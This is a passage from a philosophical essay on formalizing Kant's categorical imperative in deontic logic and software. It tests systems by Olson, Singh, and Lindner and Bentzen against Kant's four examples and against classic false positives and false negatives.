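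Prohibitions depend on the default, because the main rule only determines when a permission is provable. If a contradiction is derivable, the permission is not provable, and the default turns this into "not permissible". A one-way rule like Singh's, which infers prohibition from contradiction, could produce the same prohibitions, but the program would then give no verdict when it found no contradiction.

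Olson's logic also needs a different definition of obligation. It makes doing something for a purpose obligatory if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible, and makes omitting something for a purpose obligatory if doing it for that purpose is impermissible. Since it is impermissible for Karli to make a false promise in order to have travel money, she ought to refrain from making one for that same purpose. But refraining will not get her any money. If the background facts include this, she cannot consistently will to refrain for that purpose, so the logic makes the same maxim both obligatory and impermissible. Karli has a duty not to make the false promise, whatever her reason for refraining. The logic cannot express this duty because its verdicts apply only to acts and omissions done for a purpose.

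## Contradictions in the will and the duties to help others and develop oneself

Kant thought that humanity could get on perfectly well if nobody ever helped anyone. A program that compares the maxim of never helping with its universalized world should therefore find no contradiction. To reject the maxim, it needs a further premise, N, about what every rational agent must will. With Γ again for the background facts, and M and U(M) for willing the maxim and its universal law, a contradiction in the will has two parts:

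Γ, M, U(M) ⊬ ⊥

Γ, N, M, U(M) ⊢ ⊥

A contradiction in the will is harder to compute than a contradiction in conception, which takes only one proof. The program also has to show that there is no contradiction without the premise N, and no general procedure can do that in every case. Choosing N is harder still, because people want different things and the premise must not be a moral one. Kant's second formula has similar trouble with these duties. On two of the readings in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Bob is permitted to let Alice drown.

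### What must every rational agent will?

Kant's own argument relies on the fact that people who refuse to help others still wish for help when they need it. If N is simply that everyone has this wish, the argument rules out too much. John Rawls pointed out in his lectures on Kant that a law requiring people to help would also conflict with their wishes at times. For example, Karli, who wants help when her own car breaks down, may want to stay in bed when Jan needs the same help. A program that rejected every law that could frustrate a wish would therefore reject a law requiring help as well as a law of refusing it.

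Rawls therefore appealed to "true human needs", such as food, rest and education, which people have whatever else they want. The agent compares a world where nobody helps with a world where people help each other, without knowing their own place in either. Only mutual help secures these needs. Because agents don't know their place, a rich and healthy person can't reason that refusing to help will probably benefit them. But the designer of a program that applies this test has to supply the list of needs, and the program chooses between worlds instead of looking for a contradiction.

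Kleingeld (2023), in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*, starts from Kant's principle that to will an end is to will the means. People cannot predict their future ends, so they will the means to whatever ends they may come to have, including help if they need it. Willing that nobody help anyone would contradict this. Kleingeld also applies the premise to killing out of hatred, which is hard to condemn on the practical reading. Someone who willed that maxim as a law would be willing that others kill them under the same conditions, which would prevent them from pursuing any of their other ends.

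A hardy loner might avoid a contradiction in the will by giving up every end that takes more than one person. Duindam's rule about means, in *Deriving Positive Duties from Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, allows this because it requires an agent either to will the necessary means or to give up the end. Kleingeld argues that someone who neither gives nor accepts help irrationally sets ends while rejecting the means to them, but this is true only if the person keeps those ends.

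Barbara Herman and Onora O'Neill have a better answer, which is that human agents depend on one another. An agent cannot give up certain ends, such as staying alive and able to think, because pursuing anything else depends on them. No human being can be sure of achieving these ends alone. Duindam, discussing their work, notes that even becoming independent of other people would probably take some help. This version of N seems the most suitable for a program, because it combines a claim about what agency requires with an ordinary fact about human beings. However, it supports only a narrow duty. People could still pursue their ends if nobody ever helped anyone move house, so a maxim of refusing that kind of help would pass.

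### Olson's proof about refusing to help

In Olson's third example, Karli's maxim is never to help others, in order to have time for leisure. The proof uses two background facts:

- Leisure: every agent wills to have leisure time.
- Dependence: an agent is alive only if some other agent helps them.

It also uses the rule called Necessity, in the form that anyone who wills anything is alive. Suppose Karli wills both her maxim and its universal law:

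1. Under the law, everyone who wills leisure time helps nobody. By Leisure and Entailment, Karli wills that nobody helps anyone.
2. By Dependence and Entailment, she wills that she is not alive.
3. By Consistency, she does not will that she is alive.
4. But she wills her maxim, so by Necessity and Entailment she wills that she is alive.

Line 4 skips a step. Necessity implies only that Karli is alive, not that she wills to be alive. The Action rule can fill the gap. If Karli acts on her maxim, she wills leisure time, and if she wills leisure time, she is alive. Her maxim therefore implies that she is alive, so by Entailment she wills to be alive.

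The repaired step is valid, but it makes being alive a condition of Karli's plan rather than one of her aims. She has to be alive when she acts, but she may not care whether she lives until next year. Olson's logic does not represent time, so it cannot distinguish being alive when she acts from being alive later. Olson supports Dependence by pointing out that people need care as infants and doctors when they are ill. But if the law took effect only now, Karli would already have received care as an infant, and she could be alive today even if nobody helped her from tomorrow on.

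If the law applies at all times, the imagined world has no living adults in it. Kleingeld suggests that Kant simply left children out of the picture. Olson's premises do not, and they make the universalized world impossible. The following derivation, which is not in Olson's paper, doesn't depend on what Karli wills:

1. By Leisure and the universal law, nobody helps anyone.
2. By Dependence, nobody is alive.
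3. By Necessity, nobody wills anything.
4. But by Leisure, everybody wills leisure time.

The law therefore contradicts the background facts. Under Kant's classification, this would be a contradiction in conception and would give Karli a perfect duty, the result Olson wanted to avoid.

The two background facts are also doubtful. The proof works only if everybody wants leisure. If a single nurse doesn't, the law doesn't apply to that nurse, who may keep Karli alive, and the proof fails. For the same reason, someone whose purpose in refusing to help is spite would pass the test, because most people don't share that purpose.

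The claim that people depend on help is plausible only if "help" includes what doctors and farmers do for money. But then Karli's maxim rules out almost any job, and she could fulfil her duty to help by working in a café. If "help" means unpaid help, many adults can live without it.

A version closer to Herman and O'Neill would replace Dependence and Necessity with two other premises:

- Aid: nobody can rely on achieving their ends unless others will help them when they need it.
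- Ends: anyone who wills anything wills to be able to rely on achieving their ends.

If Karli wills that nobody help anyone, then by Aid she wills that she cannot rely on achieving her ends, which contradicts Ends. The universalized world is now possible, since adults could survive in it with some luck. The contradiction appears only when we add what Karli must will.

Olson's formal definition needs a similar change. It counts a maxim as a contradiction in the will if there is some ψ for which

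Wills(a, φ) ⊢ ψ

Γ, Wills(a, M), Wills(a, UL(M)) ⊢ Wills(a, ψ) ∧ Wills(a, ¬ψ)

where M is now the maxim itself and UL(M) its universal law. In words, ψ is true of anyone who wills anything, and the agent wills both ψ and its negation. The first line should be Wills(a, φ) ⊢ Wills(a, ψ), so that ψ is something every agent wills and not just a condition of willing. Like Olson's definition of a contradiction in conception, this one also fails to separate the two kinds, so one has to require that the premises be consistent when the premise about necessary ends is left out.

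### Helping someone for the sake of leisure

Olson derives a corollary from the proof:

Obl( For( ∃x Does(Karli, help(x)), LeisureTime(Karli) ) )

or "Karli must help somebody in order to have leisure time". This follows from Olson's definition of obligation, which reverses the act and leaves the purpose alone. But helping people usually uses up leisure time, so Karli could rarely act on this maxim, which by the Means rule requires that helping cause her to have leisure.

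Kant's duty of beneficence is a duty to make other people's happiness one's own end, so the agent's purpose should change. Olson writes that a contradiction in the will commands the agent to adopt the necessary end ψ, but in this proof ψ is "Karli is alive". Karli would therefore acquire a duty to stay alive rather than a duty to make other people's happiness her end.

### Letting one's talents rust

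Olson does not formalize Kant's example of the man who neglects his talents for the sake of amusement. The maxim is easy to write in the same notation:

For( ∀t ¬Does(Karli, develop(t)), Amused(Karli) )

The maxim of neglecting one's talents for amusement becomes the universal law that everyone who wills to be amused develops no talents. Kant accepted that such a world could exist, but he added the premise that a rational being necessarily wills the development of all his capacities, because they "serve and are given to him for all sorts of possible purposes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody has time to develop every talent, and that rationality requires developing at most some of them. If the premise includes "all", the test would make it wrong for a violinist never to learn chess.

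A weaker attempt keeps the premise Ends and adds the fact that nobody can rely on achieving their ends without developing some talent of their own (Skill).

1. If Karli wills her maxim, then by Action and Entailment she wills that she develops no talents.
2. By Skill and Entailment, she wills that she cannot rely on achieving her ends.
3. By Ends, she wills that she can. This violates Consistency.

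The derivation works, but it never uses the universal law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem in Kant's argument. If rational agents must will to develop their talents, then neglecting them is irrational whether or not the maxim is universalized. Irrational conduct also isn't necessarily immoral. For example, someone who wants to catch a train but doesn't leave the house in time is irrational but has done nothing wrong.

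The encyclopedia repairs the argument by bringing in other people's talents. Karli cannot enjoy playing the piano unless others have learned to build pianos and written music. One can therefore replace Skill with the premise that nobody can rely on achieving their ends unless other people develop talents. Karli can now be idle as long as others are not, but if everyone wills to be amused, a contradiction arises when she wills the universal law. This gives universalization a role again but changes the duty. Karli's fault is now that she lives off other people's efforts, whereas Kant classified the neglect of talents as a violation of a duty to oneself.

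Both versions of the premise about talents are factual, whereas Ends is a standard of rationality. A survey would find people who do not care what they will be able to do in ten years, but their existence would not refute Ends. It is also not a moral standard, since a burglar who practises picking locks meets it. A designer who instead wrote "everyone wills to develop their talents" would come close to assuming the verdict. As with the false-promise proof, the designer should also check that the contradiction disappears when the universal law is deleted.

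### Can the test make a maxim obligatory?

So far the test has only prohibited maxims of refusal. Samuel Kahn argues in *Nary an Obligatory Maxim from Kant's Universalizability Tests* that it can do no more than this. If universalizability were the only standard, no maxim would be obligatory. The usual derivation of a duty to help, which Herman and several other Kantians have used, goes like this:

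1. The maxim "never help anyone" fails the test.
2. The maxim "sometimes help some others" passes.
3. Every agent has one of these maxims or the other.
4. Every agent must therefore adopt "sometimes help some others".

Kahn rejects line 3. A maxim is a principle by which agents govern themselves, so they cannot have one that contains concepts they lack. An earlier paper, *Positive duties, maxim realism and the deliberative field* (2017), gives the example of a person who has never heard of bulldogs and so has neither the maxim "sometimes kick bulldogs" nor the maxim "never kick bulldogs". Lacking the maxim of never helping is logically different from having a maxim of sometimes helping.

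A defender can limit line 3 to agents who are deliberating about whether to help. Kahn replies that these agents still have more than two options. Someone who comes across a car accident could adopt "always help accident victims" or "always help accident victims when I am the only one around". Both are permissible, so neither is obligatory. A defender can also argue that anyone who promotes their own happiness must promote everyone's. Kahn objects that, by that reasoning, a person who wants to become a professor would have to promote everyone's becoming a professor.

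These arguments seem right about particular maxims, but they do not rule out a weaker duty. The 2017 paper allows that testing every maxim might show that an agent must adopt one from a certain set, and denies only that this is a positive duty. In deontic logic, this requirement would be O(p ∨ q), which implies neither Op nor Oq. That seems to describe an imperfect duty reasonably well, since such a duty is supposed to leave the agent a choice.

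The weaker duty still needs a reason why the agent must adopt any maxim from the set. If Karli never decides against helping people but just never gets round to it, she has no maxim of refusal for the test to reject. A program cannot test a maxim of merely failing to help either, because, as Duindam puts it, adopting one would be like attempting to commit an unintentional crime.

Duindam proposes asking instead whether Karli could rationally fail to will that everyone adopt other people's happiness as an end. All agents have a second-order end of achieving whatever ends they have. Other people's beneficence is a necessary means to some of those ends. Karli must therefore will that everyone, including herself, be beneficent. Duindam derives the duty to perfect oneself from the same second-order end.

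Kahn (2023) replies that the derivation about self-perfection never appeals to the formula of universal law, only to instrumental reasoning about ends. The first attempt at the talents case above has the same fault. Duindam's argument about beneficence does involve a universal law, but it also has a gap. Karli needs enough other people to help her, but she doesn't need everyone to be beneficent, least of all herself. If she wills no law on the matter, people may go on helping her as they do now. The argument works only if she has to choose between universal beneficence and universal refusal, and the rule about means and ends does not require that choice.

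### How to encode "sometimes and to some extent"

Even if the test could establish a duty to help, a program would need a formula for how much. Olson's corollary requires only that there be somebody whom Karli helps. One favour in her whole life would be enough. There are several stronger options:

- Recurrence: at every time, there is a later time at which Karli helps someone. Temporal logic, the logic of "always" and "eventually", can express this as □◇H. No finite record of her behaviour could ever violate it, though, because she might still help tomorrow.
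- A quota: Karli helps at least n times a year. This is easy to check, but Kant's test does not supply n. Duindam objects to duties such as "sometimes donate to charity" because they apply equally to the richest and the poorest. Karli could also meet her quota in January and let a child drown in February.
- A default rule: if somebody needs help, and it is consistent to assume that Karli has no stronger competing claim on her, she helps. This covers the child, but it removes the latitude. Karli would have to spend every free evening helping people unless her own leisure counted as a competing claim, and the designer would have to decide how strong a claim it was.

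Duindam separates duties, which are general rules, from obligations, which are what a duty requires on a particular occasion. The duty to have other people's happiness as an end produces an obligation to save a life when one can easily do so without great harm to oneself. A designer could write such cases as conditional obligations in dyadic deontic logic, where the condition is that somebody's life is in danger and Karli can easily save them without great harm, and use recurrence with a deadline for everything else. This combination is more plausible than any of the three options alone.

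The designer still has to say which needs are serious enough and which burdens on the helper are small enough. Kant's test can help with the needs, because the designer can test narrower maxims of refusal separately. On Herman and O'Neill's premise, a maxim of refusing to help people move house passes, while a maxim of refusing to rescue them from drowning fails. The test is less useful for the burdens. Suppose Karli refuses to risk her life to save others. She might die if everyone refused, because nobody would take the risk for her, but she might also die saving somebody else if everyone had to take such risks. Both laws threaten an end she cannot give up. Rawls found the same difficulty when the premise was only about wishes.

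## Kant's four examples as test cases

Kant's four maxims are the nearest thing these systems have to a shared benchmark, because Kant published his own verdicts in 1785 and anyone can compare a program's answers with them. The table scores Singh's and Olson's formalizations of universal law, along with Lindner and Bentzen's program for Kant's second formula. Its entries mean the following:

- Derived: the system reaches Kant's verdict from premises that few people would dispute.
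- Contested premise: it reaches Kant's verdict only with a premise that a reasonable critic could reject.
- Not attempted: the paper contains no proof or model of the case.
- Wrong verdict: the system's answer differs from Kant's, whether or not Kant was right.

| System | Suicide | False promise | Neglected talents | Refusing help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | not attempted | not attempted | not attempted | not attempted |
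| Olson | not attempted | contested premise | not attempted | contested premise |
| Lindner and Bentzen, strict test | contested premise | derived | wrong verdict | wrong verdict |
| Lindner and Bentzen, strict test plus a duty to benefit people | contested premise | derived | wrong verdict | contested premise |

Singh's row is empty because the paper's Isabelle proofs are about lying, joking and the murderer at the door, even though its running example is the false promise. The abstract of Singh's longer thesis names the same applications. A proof about the false promise would not have added much, since the printed axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim. Olson also has a proof about murder, which is not one of Kant's four examples. The table omits Kroy's formula because the formula cannot condemn any act without an added moral premise.

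Neither Singh nor Olson covers suicide or neglected talents, the two examples that concern duties to oneself. The omission probably has to do with the test itself, which Korsgaard thinks works best against people who make an exception of themselves, such as a liar who relies on everyone else's honesty. Someone who ends his life or wastes his talents need not be relying on other people to behave differently.

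### Suicide and the purpose of self-love

In *About the Groundwork*, McCarty (2017) divides Kant's suicide maxim into the usual three parts. The circumstances are that a longer life threatens more trouble than pleasure, the act is to shorten it, and the end is happiness, meaning the avoidance of suffering that no later happiness would make up for. Kant objects that the function of self-love is to further life, so a nature in which it led people to destroy life would contradict itself and could not last.

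Suppose Bob wants to end his life to escape constant pain. On the practical reading, we imagine everyone in his circumstances doing the same. Bob still escapes his pain, so universalizing the maxim does not defeat its purpose, and the maxim would pass the corrected version of Singh's condition. Uleman (2016), in *No King and No Torture*, adds that there is no contradiction in the will either, because Bob is giving up all his further ends. She quotes Henry Allison, who calls the failure of Kant's argument "one of the few truly non-contentious claims" in Kant scholarship.

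A designer who wants Kant's verdict could add teleological premises. In the terms of Olson's logic, three would be enough:

- Purpose: the natural purpose of self-love is to preserve life.
- Misfit: if everyone in Bob's circumstances ended their life out of self-love, self-love would not be the instinct best adapted to preserving life.
- Harmony: every rational agent wills that each instinct be the one best adapted to its natural purpose.

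The derivation is then short:

1. If Bob wills the universal law, then by Misfit and Entailment he wills that self-love is not the instinct best adapted to preserving life.
2. By Purpose and Harmony, he wills that it is.
3. This violates Consistency, so the maxim is impermissible.

The derivation needs the universal law, which is an advantage over simply declaring that suicide misuses self-love. But each premise is open to objection. McCarty reports the philosopher Bruce Aune's suggestion that a rational person's self-love might aim at the most satisfying span of life. If the designer enters that as the purpose, Bob's act is consistent with it and his maxim passes. McCarty says Kant would resist this change because he argued that nature cannot have given us practical reason in order to make us happy, since instinct would have done that job better. But that argument is about reason, and it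 leaves open what self-love is for.

Self-love would still keep most people alive if everyone adopted Kant's suicide maxim, so it is badly adapted to its purpose only if an instinct must serve its purpose in every case. By that standard, sexual desire is badly adapted to preserving the species if couples who want no children use contraception. Kant listed the "unnatural use" of sexual inclination alongside suicide among the vices that oppose nature's aims. Anyone designing a formal test who disagrees with him about sex would have to explain why the premise covers self-love but not sexual desire.

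Harmony is the hardest premise to defend. As Korsgaard objects, nothing in Bob's maxim commits him to wanting the instinct to work. Stapleford replies that she misunderstands the role of teleology in Kant's test. But Uleman also rejects the teleological reading, because Kant treats natural purposes as a guide for investigating nature. If something does not fit our account of nature's purposes, we have to revise the account. On this view, the fact that self-love sometimes leads people to end their lives is evidence against Purpose and does not show that those people acted wrongly.

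Uleman tries to save Kant's argument by reading "nature" as a community of rational beings living under moral laws. Such a community needs its members to value free rational willing. It also relies on their ordinary desires and fears, including the desire to stay alive, because these give them a reason to obey when respect for morality is not enough. She argues that acting on the suicide maxim means rejecting both, so moral law would have no basis if the maxim were a universal law. This may be good Kant scholarship, but it does not help a programmer much, because the program would need the moral premise that every agent must will the conditions of a moral community.

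Olson's logic would condemn Bob's maxim without any of this, though for a bad reason. The following derivation is not in the paper:

1. Suppose Bob ends his life in order to be free of pain. By Action, he does end his life, and he wills to be free of pain.
2. Nobody who ends their life is alive, so Bob is not alive.
3. By Necessity, anyone who wills anything is alive, so Bob is alive.

The contradiction arises before anyone universalizes the maxim, again because the logic does not represent time. It implies that no one has ever ended their life for a purpose, which is false. By the same reasoning, a soldier who knowingly dies to shield others would also be acting wrongly. The benchmark would count this mistake as a correct answer.

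### Lindner and Bentzen's causal models

The only system in the table with a model of suicide does not use universalization. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* implements the formula of humanity, which tells people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, never merely as a means but always also as an end. A designer describes each situation with a causal agency model, which contains:

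- the acts available to the agent, the background conditions and the possible consequences, each of which is either true or false,
- equations that determine which consequences occur,
- the goals of each act,
- the people who count morally, including the agent,
- a list of which acts and consequences affect which people, and whether they do so positively or negatively.

One event causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. With this definition, the model can express Kant's two notions:

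- An act treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively.
- On Reading 1, an act treats a person as a means if the act, or something it causes, affects that person and also causes one of the goals.
- On Reading 2, it is enough that the act or anything it causes affects the person, even as a side effect.

The strict test permits an act if

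∀p ( Means(p) → End(p) )

or "everyone whom the act treats as a means, it also treats as an end".

The two readings differ on the trolley problem, where pulling a lever diverts a tram from a track with five people to a track with one. The one person's death is a side effect that does not help save the five. As Lindner and Bentzen explain, Reading 1 therefore permits pulling the lever and Reading 2 forbids it, while both readings permit doing nothing. Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice of reading to the designer.

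The test is part of HERA, a Python library for ethical reasoning. The user writes a model in a short text file, and the program checks whether the formula is true in that model. Each model has finitely many true-or-false variables and no causal loops, so the check always finishes, unlike a search for a contradiction in a richer logic.

The test can forbid acts that harm nobody. If Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will make Celia happy, he treats Alice as a means and not as an end. If he adds Alice's happiness to his goals, the gift becomes permissible. Lindner and Bentzen accept that this is demanding, since a taxi passenger must also have the driver's earnings among his goals.

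#### The false promise and suicide

In the false-promise model, Bob borrows $100 from Alice with the goal of keeping it forever. This goal harms Alice, and the loan both affects her and is a cause of the goal, so both readings forbid it. The verdict does not depend on how lenders would behave if everyone made false promises, which is why this is the only example in the table with the entry "derived". But the model contains no promise, so the program shows only that Bob may not take Alice's money for good, and the deception is left untested. The designer could use the same model, with a different name for the act, if Bob took the $100 from Alice's purse.

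In the suicide model, Bob's act affects him and causes his death, which is his goal. The model's designer lists no effect of death on Bob, so no goal affects him positively, and the test forbids the act. Lindner and Bentzen contrast this with a man who amputates his leg to survive. The amputation harms him, but his goal, survival, benefits him, so the test permits it.

However, Lindner and Bentzen introduce Bob as someone who wants relief from pain. If the designer adds "Bob's pain ends" as a consequence of his death, makes it the goal in place of death, and lists it as good for him, the model has the same moral structure as the amputation, and the test permits the suicide. Lindner and Bentzen would object that Bob cannot benefit from a goal that destroys him. That position is reasonable, but it is a premise about death that someone has to enter by hand. It also fits awkwardly with their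 trolley model, in which not surviving affects people negatively.

Olson objects that the approach rests on an "informal and subjective notion of affect". The suicide case supports this objection, because changing a single entry in the list of effects changes the verdict.

#### Refusing help and neglecting talents

The strict test lets Bob leave Alice to drown, but this depends on how the designer writes one equation. In the published model, Alice drowns if there has been an accident and Bob does not rescue her. "Refrain" does not appear in the equation, so it does not count as a cause of her death, and Bob does not treat her as a means. The designer could have written that she drowns if there has been an accident and Bob refrains. The outcomes would be the same, because Bob always either rescues Alice or refrains, never both. But refraining would then cause Alice's death, so on Reading 2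 Bob would treat her as a means, and the test would forbid refraining.

Lindner and Bentzen reach Kant's verdict differently, by adding a "meritorious principle" for wide duties. It requires an agent to choose, from the acts that pass the strict test, one whose goals benefit the most people. Rescuing Alice benefits one person and refraining benefits nobody, so Bob must rescue her.

This principle compares acts only by how many people they benefit, not by how much. Suppose Bob can either save Alice from drowning or entertain two bored friends. Entertaining the friends passes the published version of the strict test and benefits more people, so the principle requires it. Lindner and Bentzen mention a possible second condition, to protect as many people as possible from being harmed by circumstances. This would favour saving Alice, unless the designer counted boredom as a harm. The principle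 also removes most of the latitude that makes the duty imperfect, because Bob may choose freely only between acts that benefit the same number of people.

Lindner and Bentzen concede that their formalism cannot handle the case of neglected talents. In this example, Bob could become a great artist but would rather enjoy life. Both goals benefit him, so the strict test permits both, and the meritorious principle treats them as equal. Adding an audience that would enjoy his art would make the principle favor working, as Kant does. To their credit, Lindner and Bentzen reject this addition because Kant describes the duty as one that Bob owes to himself.

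### How much can four known answers show?

All four of Kant's maxims are morally wrong, so a program that prohibits everything would classify them all correctly. Singh's axiom comes close to prohibiting everything, and the four examples would not have revealed this problem. Requiring the program to identify the type of duty each maxim violates would make the benchmark harder, but it still would not test whether the program can recognize a harmless maxim. The examples also include no violence against other people, although the readings of "contradiction" differ most on killing.

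Designers also know the answers before they start. Lindner and Bentzen say that their examples do not formally prove the definition correct, and use them to discuss its appeal. Singh checked the system against its eight tests while building it. This is good software practice, but passing a test that guided the design is weak evidence that the finished system will work on new cases. The suicide and drowning models show how little a designer has to change to get a different answer. Each alternative is a reasonable description of the situation, so a designer could end up with the one that agrees with Kant without acting in bad faith.

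The right answer for the suicide example is also unclear. Most Kant scholars think Kant's verdict does not follow from the formula of universal law. If they are right, a program that implements the formula faithfully should not condemn Bob's maxim, and would lose a point for it. The benchmark has to measure agreement with either Kant's verdicts or what his principle implies, because the two differ on this example.

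The examples would be more informative if designers fixed the background facts in advance and paired each maxim with a permissible one that uses the same facts. The amputation serves as the permissible partner for suicide. For the false promise, the obvious partner is a loan that the borrower intends to repay. Olson's published premises imply that this loan is impermissible once anyone has made a false promise. The loan also fails Lindner and Bentzen's test if it affects Alice, the lender, and Bob's only goal is to pay his rent. To borrow from her permissibly, he would have to make some benefit to her one of his goals.

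## Acceptable maxims condemned and wrong maxims passed

Kant's four examples can't show whether a program condemns harmless maxims, so a designer has to look for others. For well over a century, critics of Kant have collected harmless maxims that seem to fail his test, mostly to argue that the test is useless. A false positive is an acceptable maxim that the test condemns, and a false negative is a wrong maxim that it passes. Some of the literature reverses these terms. *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* (2015), for example, is about acceptable maxims that fail.

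### Harmless maxims that fail

The best-known false positives are these:

- Relieving poverty. F. H. Bradley, following Hegel, objected in 1876 that "succour the poor" contradicts itself, because if everyone did it there would be no poor people left to help.
- Refusing bribes. Franz Brentano pointed out in 1889 that if everybody refused bribes, nobody would offer them. By Kant's reasoning about deposits, the law of refusing would then abolish itself, so one may accept a bribe.
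- Collecting toy trains. Onora O'Neill's example, from 1975, is the maxim of buying clockwork trains and never selling them. If nobody sold trains, nobody could buy one.
- Playing tennis on Sundays at ten, when the courts are empty because other people are at church. Sensen (2014), in *Universalizing as a Moral Demand*, traces this case to T. M. Scanlon, by way of Barbara Herman. If everyone played then, nobody would get a court.
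- Training to be the best. Sensen's athlete wants to be an exception, which not everyone can be.
- Paying a credit card bill on time. Sensen notes that card companies depend on customers who pay late and owe interest, so universal punctuality would put an end to credit cards.

Korsgaard answers Bradley by appealing to the maxim's purpose. People help the poor to relieve them, and a world without poverty achieves this better. The same answer applies to refusing bribes, since an official who refuses them to keep her decisions honest loses nothing if nobody offers her one. The maxim of O'Neill's train collector passes once it includes the purpose of having a collection, because the law then does not apply to shops, which sell trains to make money.

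The credit card case is harder because the result depends on Karli's purpose. If she pays on time to avoid interest, she would also avoid it in a world without cards. But if she wants a month's free credit, other customers' interest pays for it, and her purpose would fail if they all paid on time too.

### Wrong maxims that pass

Allen Wood's example of a false negative is the maxim of making a lying promise on Tuesday, August 21, to a person named Hildreth Milton Flitcraft. Even as a universal law, this maxim would hardly damage trust in promises. *Formulating Maxims* draws on Wood's examples to propose a rule that maxims may not contain names, dates or times. A program can enforce this rule without moral judgment by scanning the maxim for such terms.

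The rule does not stop a thief who describes his victim in general terms. *Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* (2010) quotes Derek Parfit's "rarity objection", in which the victim is a woman in white who is eating strawberries and has reached the last page of Spinoza's *Ethics*. The thief's maxim is to steal a wallet in exactly these circumstances. Nobody else is likely to get the chance, so he can will the maxim as a universal law.

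Killing out of revenge, the hard case for the practical reading, passes the test too. Korsgaard rejects the attempt to condemn this maxim by assuming that the killer also wants to get away with it, because a killer who did not mind the consequences would still pass.

### When one policy covers good and bad acts

Parfit's other objection concerns what he calls mixed maxims. According to *The mixed maxims objection to Kant*, he attacks the test on which an act is wrong if the agent does it on a maxim that one cannot will to be a universal law. Suppose Karli's maxim is to increase her wealth by every safe means, which was Kant's maxim for the man who keeps a deposit that nobody can prove was made. This maxim fails the test. If Karli repays a debt to Jan only because Jan would otherwise sue her, she is acting on that maxim, so the test makes her repayment wrong.

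Hoesch and Sticker's *Parfit’s Mixed Maxim Objection against the Formula of Universal Law Reconsidered* reports that Parfit would drop maxims and ask whether one could will that everyone perform certain types of act. A program would then not need to know Karli's policy. But her repayment belongs to many types, including "paying a debt" and "doing whatever is profitable", and someone has to choose among them.

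A less drastic repair is to permit an act if at least one passing maxim would lead to it. Karli may then repay Jan, because "repay what I borrow" passes. But this makes the rarity objection worse, because the program would search an unlimited supply of maxims for one that passes, and for almost any theft it could find one as narrow as the strawberry maxim.

### The tennis player in two systems

The derivations in this part and the next are new and do not appear in either paper. Suppose Karli belongs to a tennis club with 200 members and four courts. She plays on Sundays at ten because the courts are quiet then. The background facts are:

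- Demand: all 200 members want a quiet game.
- Capacity: the courts are quiet only if at most 12 members are playing.

In Hooker and Kim's formula, Karli's reasons are that she wants a quiet game (C₁) and that the courts are quiet on Sundays at ten (C₂). Her plan passes only if she can rationally believe that everyone could adopt it while her reasons still apply and she plays at that time. The test then goes as follows:

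1. Suppose everyone adopts the plan and Karli's reasons still apply. The courts are then quiet on Sundays at ten.
2. C₂ is a fact about the courts, so it holds for every member. By Demand, so does C₁.
3. All 200 members therefore play on Sundays at ten.
4. By Capacity, the courts are not quiet, which contradicts line 1.

Karli cannot rationally believe that the formula's conditions all hold at once, so the test condemns her plan. But the plan leaves out one of her reasons. She would not miss a friend's wedding for a game of tennis, so she plays only if she has nothing more important to do. Hooker and Kim's generality requirement allows this condition because she does insist on it. If only ten members are free on Sunday mornings, ten people play, the courts stay quiet, and the plan passes with the condition added.

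The new verdict depends on how many members are free. If 30 were free and most had never thought of playing then, the plan would fail again, even with a better description of Karli's reasons.

In Olson's logic, the maxim is

For( Does(Karli, playSundayAtTen), QuietGame(Karli) )

and the universal law is that everyone who wills to have a quiet game plays on Sunday at ten. The derivation applies the Entailment rule only to the facts listed, since the unrestricted rule condemns far too much.

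1. If Karli wills the law, then by Demand and Entailment she wills that all 200 members play on Sunday at ten.
2. By Capacity, none of them has a quiet game. By Causation and Entailment, she therefore wills that playing then does not cause her to have one.
3. By Consistency, she does not will that it does.
4. If she wills her maxim, then by Means and Entailment she wills that it does.

This makes her maxim impermissible. But suppose the designer writes the act as play(SundayAtTen), with the time as a name. The name occurs only in the act, so Olson's procedure replaces it with "there is", and the law becomes that everyone who wills a quiet game plays at some time. Twenty sessions of ten players would give every member a quiet game, so Olson's rule should now permit the maxim. Olson seems to intend this treatment, since the paper rules out a law under which everyone acts at the same time and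 place.

*False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* gives the example of the maxim "I'll withdraw all my savings on April 15th". This maxim also passes if the date is replaced with "some day", because banks can cope if everyone withdraws their savings on some day or other. With the same replacement, the maxim of the man who lies to Flitcraft fails, because his law becomes that everyone who wants money makes a false promise to somebody on some day. However, some acts are wrong because of when they are done. Someone who runs an electric heater at six o'clock, when the power company has begged people not to, would pass because the grid can cope if everyone runs a heater at some time.

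### The rival in two systems

Karli plans to train every day in order to beat Jan in a race. Jan also wants to win but is not training. Their times in minutes would be:

| | Without training | With daily training |
|---|---|---|
| Karli | 41 | 38 |
| Jan | 40 | 37 |

Karli will beat her rival Jan if she trains and Jan does not. In Hooker and Kim's formula, Karli's plan is to train because she wants to beat her rival and will win if she trains. Jan will win if she trains, whatever Karli does, so the same reasons apply to her. If everyone adopts the plan, Jan therefore trains, and Karli loses even if she trains too. One of Karli's reasons then no longer holds, so her plan fails the test.

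Jan's plan to train passes, because she wins even if Karli trains too. The test therefore permits the more gifted runner to train to win, but not the less gifted one. If Karli did not know Jan's times, she could rationally believe that she would win anyway, and her plan would also pass.

For Olson's logic, a designer might copy the proof about murdering a rival for a job. The maxim is

For( Does(Karli, trainDaily), Beats(Karli, Jan) )

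and the law is that whoever wills to beat somebody trains daily. The copied background facts would be:

- Rival: Jan wills to beat Karli.
- Edge: training daily causes one to beat a rival only if the rival does not train daily.

If Karli's maxim were a universal law, Jan would train too. Edge is the premise that training causes one of them to win only if the other does not train, so it implies that Karli's training would not cause her to win. Her maxim requires that it does, which makes it impermissible, and Jan's maxim fails for the same reason. But Edge is false, because if both train, Jan wins by a minute and would have lost without training.

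If the four times replace Edge, Jan's maxim passes the test but Karli's still fails. Each wills to beat the other, so under the law both train, and Jan wins. Karli's training then does not cause her to beat Jan, and the contradiction returns, this time from true premises.

Training and murder fail in the same way here, since each works only if the rival does not do it too. Many other innocent acts work only because most people don't do them. Sensen compares a driver who avoids a traffic jam by taking another route with one who uses the emergency lane. Both get ahead only because most drivers stay in the jam, but only the second does anything wrong.

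### Three sources of error

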